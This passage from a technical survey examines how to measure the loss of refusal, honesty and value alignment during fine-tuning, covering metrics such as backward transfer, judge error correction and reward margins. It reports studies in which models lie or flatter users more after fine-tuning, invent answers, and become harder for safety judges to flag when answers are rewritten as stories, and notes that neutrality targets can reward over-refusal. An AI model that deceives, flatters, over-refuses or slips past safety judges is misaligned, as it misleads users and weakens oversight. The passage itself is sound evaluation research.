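| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

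Correct data lowered the deception rate in all three domains, so BWT against M0 would show a small gain in honesty from harmless fine-tuning. BWT would show no change after fine-tuning on severely wrong code, even though the deception rate changed greatly in two categories. It rose from 14.0% to 34.9% on sycophancy prompts, which test whether the model tells users what they want to hear, and fell from 36.4% to 17.1% on honesty evasion prompts.

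The test is also small. The published percentages fit 45 deceptive answers out of 167 for the released model and 61 out of 177 after training on severely wrong medical advice. This 7.5-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The totals probably differ because Hu and colleagues exclude badly formatted answers, so they did not grade the two models on quite the same prompts.

In another experiment, they mixed a little wrong medical advice into the Alpaca instruction set. When 2% of the data was wrong, Llama's honesty score on the provided-facts prompts was 10% below the released model's but about 40% below that of a model trained on Alpaca alone. The second gap is much larger only because training on Alpaca alone raised the score well above the released model's.

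A rise in honesty scores after training may not be a gain in honesty in the ordinary sense. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports experiments on Chinese Qwen models, which censor some subjects. Training on Alpaca, a control with no special honesty content, also produced high honesty scores. When a DeepSeek model had written the Alpaca answers, the scores stayed close to the baseline. One explanation in the paper is that the original answers led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. If so, the honesty scores rose because the models' values changed.

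*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different side of honesty, whether a model admits that it cannot answer. It separates self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it does not know, from self-expression, its habit of saying so. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, made it invent answers to unanswerable questions more often. Only 60 weight updates on examples that teach a model to say "I don't know" restored much of its honesty.

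Shi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's internal activations. The same probes still worked on the fine-tuned model, and they conclude that fine-tuning had damaged only self-expression. Their evidence shows that the fine-tuned model still contains the information, but not that it would use it without further training. Either way, BWT would correctly record a loss of honest behaviour, but it would not show how easily a developer could reverse that loss.

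Their results also show that "I don't know", like refusal, is the right response only to certain questions. They report F1, which rewards declining unanswerable questions and penalises declining answerable ones, and a refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The table gives both for the FalseQA test.

| Model | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
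| After HotpotQA training | 56.5 | 23.3 |
| With "I don't know" examples mixed into that training | 67.1 | 2.3 |
| With "I don't know" training afterwards | 68.6 | 20.9 |
| With the paper's own repair method | 68.3 | 17.6 |

On a test where half the questions should be declined and half answered, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of 66.7. The model with mixed-in examples seems to have declined nearly everything, since its refusal rates on the two kinds of question differ by only 2.3 points. Compared with plain HotpotQA training, its BWT would be 10.6 points higher on F1 but 21.0 points lower on the refusal gap. The paper's method, which restores weights that matter for honesty to their earlier values, raised both measures on the other four tests.

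### Values often have no correct answer

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures which positions a model takes and how they change, without treating any of them as correct, because questions such as how strongly a model should support immigration have no answer key.

Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, climate change, the death penalty and immigration. They chose the questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. The model writes five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. The stance distribution v(T) for topic T averages each of these three probabilities over all answers on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

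Two metrics follow from this. For stance s on topic T, between checkpoints t and t′,

drift magnitude = v(T) for s at t′ − v(T) for s at t.

A value of +0.20 for "support" means that the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 points. The second metric measures speed:

drift time = updates until the stance comes close to its extreme value / all updates in the training phase.

The extreme value is the highest or lowest probability that the stance reaches between t and t′, and "close" means within its 95% confidence interval. A drift time of 0.1 means that the stance came close to this value in the first tenth of training.

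Bhatia and colleagues started from four pretrained models, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion, and followed them through two phases. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca. The second was preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, with three algorithms:

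- PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises the main model for moving far from its starting point.
- DPO learns directly from the pairs but still measures progress relative to the starting model.
- SimPO has no reference model and stops pushing once the better answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of the values, and did so early. On immigration, fine-tuning the smaller Llama on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, although neither was designed to teach values. About 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

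The drift time is a coarse measure. WildChat training took about 6,000 updates, with a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 corresponds roughly to the first checkpoint, and the change may have happened much sooner. A stance that hardly moves also gets a drift time, which then mostly reflects noise. The largest drift time in the paper's comparison of the three algorithms, 0.84, is for a change of only −0.03.

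Preference optimisation with two standard datasets changed values less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the data. The better and worse answers in these datasets differ mainly in style and length, and rarely in stance. To test this explanation, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way.

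The claim that ordinary preference data causes "minimal to no" drift is a little too strong. With the UltraFeedback dataset, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than the 0.15 shift on immigration that Alpaca produced in the supervised phase. The paper presents the Alpaca shift as a clear effect.

### Signed change, distance and wanted change

Drift magnitude has a sign, unlike a distance between the two stance distributions or the other measures of distance from M0. A simple distance is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three stances. The published drift magnitudes for immigration after UltraFeedback training show the difference.

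| Algorithm | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.18 |

PPO moved the model towards support, and DPO moved it almost equally far towards opposition, so the distances alone would make their effects look the same.

Distances help find topics that need attention because opposite changes on different topics don't cancel out when averaged. But noise inflates distances, as it does FM. If random variation gives each stance's change a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected distance is about 0.06 even when nothing has changed, while the expected signed change is zero.

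Averaging signed changes across topics, as BWT would, is risky because what a "support" label means depends on the topic. On racism, one of the 11 topics, it means that the answer supports racism, while on gender equality it means that the answer supports equality. If the experimenter used the share of supportive answers as the score, becoming more racist would raise a model's BWT.

To separate wanted from unwanted change, the developer has to state a target for each topic before training, such as at least 95% opposition on racism and full neutrality on immigration. Suppose the released model's answers on immigration are 30% supportive, 60% neutral and 10% opposed. The table shows two later models whose answers moved equally far from that distribution.

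| Model | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Distance from M0 | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Later model A | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Later model B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Only model A's change is wanted. BWT works again if the score is 1 minus the distance from the target, which gives a BWT of +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B.

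The choice of target will be controversial, and even neutrality is ambiguous. GPT-4o is instructed to label an answer neutral if it avoids taking a position, so a refusal to discuss immigration gets the same label as a balanced account of the arguments. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made the models more neutral because the ChatGPT model behind its conversations tended to give refusal-style answers. A developer who aimed for neutrality could end up rewarding over-refusal.

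On some topics, a developer may not want to set a target. An honest report then gives the signed change for each stance without calling it a gain or a loss. The developer can still set a limit, such as a change of 0.10 on any stance, beyond which someone has to review the answers and decide whether to accept the change.

### A verdict for each property

| Property | BWT | FM | Area measures |
|---|---|---|---|
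| Refusal | Works against the released model if the safe response rate and harmless answer rate stay separate | Misleads, because the best earlier score may belong to a model that refused nearly everything | A trajectory average of each rate works; LCA suits only relearning |
| Honesty | Works on the share of lies if the experimenter measures beliefs again at each checkpoint; fails on truthfulness tests | Misleads, because the best score may belong to a model with few consistent beliefs | A trajectory average of the share of lies works; LCA could measure how quickly honesty returns |
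| Values | Works one topic at a time, as closeness to a stated target | Has no meaning without a target, since no stance is the best one | An average distance from the target works; drift time is more useful than LCA |

Restricting which checkpoints can count as the best one makes FM usable for refusal. For example, the experimenter could take the highest safe response rate among the checkpoints that answer at least 90% of harmless prompts. A similar rule for honesty would admit only checkpoints that hold consistent beliefs on at least as many examples as M0 did.

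## Scores that are not accuracies

BWT subtracts one score from another and then averages the differences. This assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale and on every test. Alignment scores include rates, grades from a judge model and reward margins, and the assumption fails in a different way for each.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, plain fine-tuning took Mistral's average ASR from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Which model lost more safety depends on how the loss is expressed:

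- In points, Llama lost more (27.7 against 16.6).
- As a ratio, Llama's ASR grew 5.8 times and Mistral's 1.3 times.
- In log-odds, the natural logarithm of ASR/(1 − ASR), Llama rose by 2.10 and Mistral by 0.70.
- As a share of safe responses kept, Mistral lost more. Its safe response rate fell from 47.9% to 31.3%, so it kept 65%, while Llama went from 94.2% to 66.5% and kept 71%.

The comparison in points does not hold across tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran the released and final models on three other sets of harmful requests, and the table gives the results for each set on all four scales.

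| Requests | Model | ASR before and after | Points | ASR ratio | Log-odds | Safe responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Mistral | 52.1 → 68.7 | +16.6 | 1.3 | +0.7 | 65% |
| HarmBench | Llama | 5.8 → 33.5 | +27.7 | 5.8 | +2.1 | 71% |
| AdvBench | Mistral | 35.8 → 66.3 | +30.5 | 1.9 | +1.3 | 52% |
| AdvBench | Llama | 1.2 → 12.8 | +11.6 | 11 | +2.5 | 88% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral | 41.0 → 73.5 | +32.5 | 1.8 | +1.4 | 45% |
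| JailbreakBench | Llama | 3.0 → 25.3 | +22.3 | 8.4 | +2.4 | 77% |
| OR-Bench-toxic | Mistral | 43.1 → 75.8 | +32.7 | 1.8 | +1.4 | 43% |
| OR-Bench-toxic | Llama | 4.1 → 28.6 | +24.5 | 7.0 | +2.2 | 74% |

Measured in percentage points, Llama lost more on HarmBench and Mistral lost more on the other three sets. On all four sets, Llama's loss was larger by the ASR ratio and the log-odds, while Mistral's was larger by the share of safe responses kept. A claim that one model is more fragile than another therefore means little without the scale used.

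Percentage points are the right scale for counting harm. If each model received 10,000 requests like those in HarmBench, fine-tuning would add about 1,660 harmful answers from Mistral and 2,770 from Llama. Changes in percentage points also add up over stages, so BWT can be used as is.

The ASR ratio suits a developer who already handles incidents and wants to know how that workload will grow. It is unreliable when the starting rate is low. Llama's ratio on AdvBench is computed from a starting ASR of 1.2%, and it would be half as large if that rate were 2.4%.

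The share of safe responses kept is normalised retention with the pre-alignment score set to zero. It fits cases where each training stage removes a similar fraction of the remaining protection. As with other relative measures of the safe response rate, a large proportional increase in ASR looks small when the model starts safe.

Log-odds are best for comparing how strongly the same training affected models that started at different levels. They give the same size of change for ASR as for the safe response rate, with the sign reversed, which neither ratio does. But they are undefined at 0% and 100%, and experience replay brought ASR on AdvBench to 0.0% on both models. They are also very sensitive near those limits. With 240 prompts, going from two harmful answers to one changes the log-odds by 0.70, as much as Mistral's average change under plain fine-tuning.

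For most reports on alignment loss, the best default seems to be giving the change in percentage points along with both raw rates, since readers can calculate the other three measures from those rates.

### Grades from a judge

A judge that grades answers from 0 to 100 gives more detail than a harmful-or-safe label, but nothing makes the step from 20 to 30 equal to the step from 70 to 80. The problem is easiest to see on a scale with written definitions. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well safety judges agree with people, human labellers used five levels of harm:

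1. The model refuses outright.
2. It seems to engage but redirects the user or avoids complying.
3. It gives some relevant information, with significant caveats or gaps.
4. It largely complies, with doubts or disclaimers.
5. It complies fully.

Levels 3 and above count as harmful. If the five levels are spaced evenly from 0 to 100, they score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning moves 20 of one model's 100 answers from level 2 to level 3, and 20 of another model's 100 answers from level 4 to level 5. Both models' average harm grades rise by five points, so their BWT is the same, but ASR rises by 20 points for the first model and does not change for the second.

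Even the sign of BWT can depend on the spacing between grades. In another invented case, a released model refuses half of all harmful requests outright and complies fully with the rest, while the later model partly complies with every request. If partial compliance is worth 50, the average harm grade stays at 50. If the judge tends to give such answers 35, harm seems to fall by 15 points, and if it tends to give them 65, harm seems to rise by 15. All three scorings rank refusal, partial compliance and full compliance in the same order, so the order alone can't determine which scoring is right.

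An experimenter can avoid this by reporting the share of answers at or above each level. When all of these shares move in the same direction, the average moves that way too, however the levels are numbered. In the second example, the share at level 3 or above rises from 50% to 100% while the share at level 4 or above falls from 50% to zero, so no single average can show whether the model became safer.

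A cut-off on a graded scale also needs to be checked against human ratings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a judge that scores harm from 0 to 1 and kept answers scoring above 0.5. Human labellers rated 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, which must be an error because it also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm. Most of the answers came from attacks, one of which tried up to 10,000 variants of each request, so the judge had many chances to flag a harmless answer. The share of flagged answers that are harmful would probably be higher for ordinary requests.

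### What a reward margin measures

Reward margins need no judge. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used them to study what happens to one set of preferences when a model learns another. Their definition has two steps:

gap(model) = log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the rejected answer,

margin = β × (gap(model) − gap(reference)),

where β is a constant from the training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and equals 0.3 in these experiments. They also report relative preference accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, with ties counted as half.

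Every evaluation uses the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as its reference, so the base model has a margin of 0 and a relative accuracy of 50% by definition, however good its preferences are. A later score of 95% means that the log-probability gap between the two answers moved in the right direction on 95% of pairs, not that the model prefers the right answer on 95% of them. If the base model favours a rejected answer by 10 log-probability units and the trained model favours it by 4, the margin is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and the pair counts as a success, even though the trained model still prefers the rejected answer.

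Keeping the reference fixed matters for BWT. During training the reference moves, since DPO compares each stage's model with the model at the start of that stage. When both evaluations use the base model, its gap cancels:

margin after stage 2 − margin after stage 1 = β × (gap after stage 2 − gap after stage 1).

With a moving reference, the second margin already measures the change since stage 1, so subtracting the first margin would count the original gain as a loss. In one run, the helpfulness margin against a fixed reference fell from 0.731 to 0.228, a change of −0.503. A moving reference would have given −0.503 − 0.731 = −1.234.

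### Four preference settings

Bhandari and colleagues trained the model on two objectives in sequence, in both orders, using preference pairs from four datasets:

- HH-RLHF has separate helpful and harmless subsets. Fewer than 1% of prompts overlap and no pair has its label reversed, so the conflict comes from different kinds of conversation.
- HelpSteer2 rates answers on several attributes. The researchers built one objective from verbosity and one from coherence, pairing answers to the same prompt whose ratings differ by at least one point.
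- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal.
- UltraFeedback supplied instruction-following and honesty, two objectives that reward similar answers.

They trained LoRA adapters for one pass over at most 9,000 pairs per objective and tested them on 422 to 1,000 held-out pairs. The table shows scores on the objective learned first. Because there are only two stages, BWT is the change in that score during the second stage.

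| Setting | Order | Margin of the first objective | Change in margin | Relative accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | −0.218 | 67.0 → 61.4 | −5.6 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | −0.503 | 66.1 → 55.4 | −10.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | −0.273 | 86.1 → 80.1 | −6.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | −0.205 | 66.0 → 57.0 | −9.0 |
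| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | +2.859 | 95.6 → 95.9 | +0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | +0.608 | 67.3 → 57.4 | −9.9 |
| UltraFeedback | instructions, honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | +6.919 | 85.1 → 87.8 | +2.7 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | +7.783 | 82.4 → 84.1 | +1.7 |

The main finding is that the effect of later training varied by dataset. It weakened earlier preferences in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, left PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness almost unchanged and strengthened both UltraFeedback objectives. The UltraFeedback gains began in the first stage, when training on instruction-following alone raised relative accuracy on honesty from 50% to 84.3%.

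Margins cannot be averaged across these settings. The 2.859 rise in the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness margin came with an accuracy gain of 0.3 points, yet it outweighs the four falls in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, which sum to −1.199 and came with accuracy losses of 5.6 to 10.7 points. For the same models and test pairs, average BWT over all eight rows is +2.1 on the margin but −4.6 points on relative accuracy.

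Part of the reason is that long answers produce large margins. The paper's main text sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, while its appendix describes an average per token. The published margins are consistent with the sum. The harmlessness margin's rise of 2.859 means the gap grew by about 9.5 log-probability units, while the per-token figure for the same run grew by 0.080. Dividing 9.5 by 0.080 gives about 120 tokens, a plausible answer length.

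By the same arithmetic, a margin of 14.071 means that training had already widened the gap by 47 units on average, which multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e⁴⁷. Widening the gap further can hardly affect behaviour.

Expressing each change as a percentage of the earlier margin doesn't solve this. The four falls become 24%, 69%, 7% and 22%, but the margin on PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness rose 98% while its relative accuracy dropped by 9.9 points. This can happen if a minority of pairs gain a great deal while many others fall below the base model. Bhandari and colleagues treat the accuracy figure as the better evidence in that case, which seems right.

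### The same change, pair by pair

Bhandari and colleagues gave each pair a length-normalised margin, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The margin uses no reference model. They sorted the pairs by their margin after stage 1, divided them into four equal groups and measured how much the margin changed during stage 2. In the table, losses are negative to match BWT, whereas the paper reports them as positive.

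| Setting and first objective | Pairs that gained | Mean change | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 47.5% | −0.013 | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 39.3% | −0.042 | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 60.9% | +0.023 | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 43.1% | +0.004 | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
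| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | 71.8% | +0.080 | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | 51.3% | +0.024 | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions | 80.8% | +0.314 | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 78.3% | +0.332 | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

The verbosity score fell by 0.273 on the first margin but rose by 0.023 per token, so dividing by length and dropping the reference reversed the sign. The coherence score rose slightly on average, although it fell for most pairs. An experimenter who reported only one of these numbers could choose which conclusion to present.

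In UltraFeedback, 64% of the gain in the average for instruction-following and 77% for honesty came from the quarter of pairs on which the model already favoured the preferred answer most strongly, where improvement was least needed.

HH-RLHF helpfulness shows the reverse: the pairs the model had learned best lost the most. Some of that loss may be regression to the mean. When pairs are sorted by a score and change is measured from that same score, chance alone tends to lower the top group's scores and raise the bottom group's. The coherence row shows exactly this pattern. Helpfulness fits it only partly, because its lowest quarter did not rise. The gains in PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback are in the opposite direction to this effect, so they are firmer evidence.

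Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective directly undid the first. The weight changes for the two objectives were almost at right angles (cosine similarity between −0.007 and +0.028), so direct opposition is an unlikely cause, though they measured only the adapter weights. All of these results come from one model and one random seed. They were also measured on fixed answers that the researchers supplied, so a harmlessness margin of 16.9 cannot replace an attack success rate (ASR).

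BWT on margins is still useful for comparing checkpoints or training methods on the same pairs with the same reference. Across datasets, it is safer to average relative accuracy or the share of pairs whose margin increased.

### A judge with constant errors

A short formula shows how the judge's errors distort ASR. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the chance that the judge flags a harmful answer, and FPR the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one. Harmful answers contribute TPR × p to the flagged total and safe ones contribute FPR × (1 − p), so

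observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for judges that mark answers as correct. If the judge's error rates are the same for the released model and a later one, the first term cancels in the subtraction:

observed change = (TPR − FPR) × true change.

Constant errors therefore shrink measured forgetting. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones turns a true loss of 20 points into 16. FM shrinks by the same factor. Normalised retention is unaffected because the factor cancels between its numerator and denominator. The ASR ratio is distorted most, because the FPR does not cancel when one measured rate is divided by another. If the true rate rises from 2% to 10%, the same judge reports 11.6% and 18%, so a fivefold increase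 appears as a rise of about 55%.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The experimenter has to estimate both of the judge's error rates from human-labelled answers, and dividing by a number below one also enlarges the noise. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Getting a confidence interval less than ten points wide then takes about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited test answers. An interval that wide is too coarse for comparing protective methods that differ by a point or two.

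Error rates from another study may not apply either. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested the HarmBench classifier, the judge that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, on 100 answers with human labels. The classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers and flagged 22% of the safe ones, so TPR − FPR was 0.66. Dividing by 0.66 would raise Mistral's loss from 16.6 points to about 25. But an observed rate can never be lower than the FPR, and Llama's observed rate was well below 22%, at 5.8% for the released model and 1.2% after experience replay. The classifier must have flagged very few of Llama's safe answers, probably because most were plain refusals that are easy to recognise.

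### Errors that change with fine-tuning

That explanation points to a bigger difficulty. Fine-tuning can replace plain refusals with other kinds of safe answer, which the judge may find harder to recognise. When the error rates differ between M0 and a later model Mt, the formula gains two terms:

observed change = (TPR₀ − FPR₀) × (pₜ − p₀) + (TPRₜ − TPR₀) × pₜ + (FPRₜ − FPR₀) × (1 − pₜ).

Only the first term reflects a change in safety. The last term is multiplied by the share of safe answers, so a rising false positive rate distorts the score most when the model is mostly safe.

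In this invented example, a released model refuses with a stock sentence. After training on code, it gives short replies that open as if to comply but contain nothing useful. People would call these replies safe, but the judge often does not.

| Checkpoint | True harmful rate | TPR | FPR | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| M1 | 10% | 90% | 8% | 16.2% |
| M2 | 10% | 90% | 14% | 21.6% |

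Observed ASR doubles, and BWT on the safe response rate is −10.8 points against M0. The model has not become any less safe.

Eiras and colleagues found that style affects judges. They had a language model rewrite the 100 answers as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People who relabelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. On the stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Bullet points made almost no difference. False alarms rose only for Llama Guard 3, from 12% to 18% on stories and 16% on news, which is three and two more of the 50 safe answers.

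This evidence suggests that a change of style hides real forgetting more readily than it creates false forgetting. Given the HarmBench classifier's measured error rates, if the true harmful rate rose from 40% to 60% while the model drifted towards storytelling, the observed ASR would fall from 48.4% to 44.0%. A 20-point loss of safety would appear as a 4.4-point gain. However, rewriting a whole answer as a story is a bigger change than most fine-tuning would cause, and none of these studies measured a judge's errors before and after harmless fine-tuning.

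*A Coin Flip for Safety* finds much larger errors. It tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on answers from four models under five kinds of attack, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. That figure overstates the problem for ordinary safety tests, because another judge had already flagged every answer in the set as harmful. People did not label any answers that this judge had rated safe, so the study provides little information about how often judges miss harmful content across the full range of answers.

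Comparing two checkpoints is formally a comparison of two models, and an LLM judge can rank two models in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers for Gemma (TPR − FPR of about 0.09) than for Qwen (about 0.38). Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A method that starts from hand-labelled answers for each model and uses the judge only to adjust the estimates correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at about 15 points.

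Two checkpoints of one model probably differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, and grading biology answers differs from detecting harm. An experimenter who wants to correct ASR should still label a sample of answers by hand at M0 and at each later checkpoint, and publish the judge's error rates for each. Fiedler found that if the true difference is close to zero, a shared correction can mislead even when the error rates look similar.

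Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did no human audit and describe their judges' error rates as unknown, but a rough calculation shows how high the false-alarm rate would have to be to explain the measured loss of safety. If Llama's true harmful rate had stayed at 5.8%, the classifier would have had to go from flagging none of the safe answers to flagging 29% of them to produce an ASR of 33.5%. For Mistral, it would have had to flag 35%. Both increases are far larger than those Eiras and colleagues measured, so the average loss of safety is very likely real. The smallest loss, 5.8 points on Mistral in the order science, news, code, is much less certain because a 12-point rise in the false-alarm rate would explain it. The published results include every model answer and judge label, so labelling a few hundred answers from the released and final models by hand could settle the question.

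## Counting changes prompt by prompt

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, an average over prompts can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes on many of them. For example, if a model after fine-tuning answers 20 harmful requests that it used to refuse, and refuses 20 that it used to answer, its safe response rate is unchanged and its BWT is zero.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) give a model the same questions before and after a stage of training, mark each answer right or wrong, and count the losses and gains separately.

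- Item-level forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong.
- Item-level backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right.

All other questions stay right or stay wrong, so

accuracy after − accuracy before = BT − F.

The left side is BWT for a single test. BWT is the gains minus the losses, while BT covers only the gains.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

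Harmon and colleagues use multiple-choice tests, where answers can change through guessing alone. If a model guesses at random between two options both before and after training, on average a quarter of its answers go from right to wrong (½ × ½) even though it has forgotten nothing.

Their correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. A guess is wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so for every k − 1 wrong answers there should be one lucky one. With accuracy a, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying this share by the error rate after training gives the forgetting expected from chance:

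F by chance = (1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after).

The formula for BT by chance is the same. Subtracting the chance values therefore doesn't change the difference between BT and F, except where a result would be negative and the method replaces it with zero.

The paper's worked example does not match this formula. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and raw forgetting is also 10%, so no question went from wrong to right. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives a correction of 2 percentage points, which leaves 8% forgetting. The paper reports "about 6%", which implies a correction of about 4 points.

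The formula may correct too little because it applies the overall error rate of 30% to questions that the model had guessed correctly. If the model still does not know the answers, it will get 75% of these questions wrong, and the correction should be 5 points. The model probably still does not know many of the answers, since a question that was too hard before training is often too hard afterwards.

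Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling, the most that a model could have forgotten:

maximum F = (k × a before − 1)/(k − 1).

In the example this ceiling is 73.3%, so forgetting 8% of the questions means losing about 11% of what the model knew. The ceiling for BT uses the same expression with the accuracy after training, which is 60% here. Refusal involves no guessing among options, so its ceiling is the released model's safe response rate.

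### Losses and gains in nearly 30 models

The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public tests. The table gives corrected totals, as percentages of all questions, for some of the smaller models and one larger model, INTELLECT-2.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
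| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

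Instruction tuning and reasoning training greatly improved mathematics scores, by up to 35 points for R1-Distill Llama, but that model lost 29 points on questions about culture. Larger models generally forgot less. When training used a lot of reasoning data, the results varied so much that Harmon and colleagues found no single factor to explain them, though training on a narrow range of data seemed to do more damage. Averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint did not reliably help.

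Some of the losses are formatting errors. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program or gave a number where the test required a letter, and the scoring program marked these answers wrong.

For models that started from a chat model, the study includes a group of safety and truthfulness questions, such as TruthfulQA and questions about morals and law. After correction for guessing, OpenThinker3 7B answered 50.0% of these questions correctly before training and 48.5% after. The average fell by 1.5 points, but the model lost the correct answer on 8.7% of the questions and gained it on 7.5%. The losses were about one in six of the questions it had answered correctly before training. These are multiple-choice questions, so the result does not show how the model responds to harmful requests.

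The correction also leaves some noise. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the models answered at 0.6, so a model that gets a question right two times in three will sometimes appear to forget it. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed INTELLECT-2, so its 1.3% and 1.4% are probably close to what noise alone produces in a large model. Smaller models may well show more noise.

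### Refusals that flip when nothing has changed

To apply the method to refusal, an experimenter can replace "right" with "safe" and "wrong" with "harmful". F is then the share of harmful requests that M0 handled safely and the later model answered harmfully, and BT is the share that changed from harmful to safe. Harmless prompts need a separate count, with "answered" in place of "safe".

Sampling noise, like lucky guesses, can produce apparent changes in behavior. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 20% of the time, both before and after fine-tuning. If the experimenter collects one answer from each checkpoint, the chance of a safe answer followed by a harmful one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The chance of the reverse is also 16%, so the outcome flips in 32% of comparisons even though the rate of harmful answers hasn't changed.

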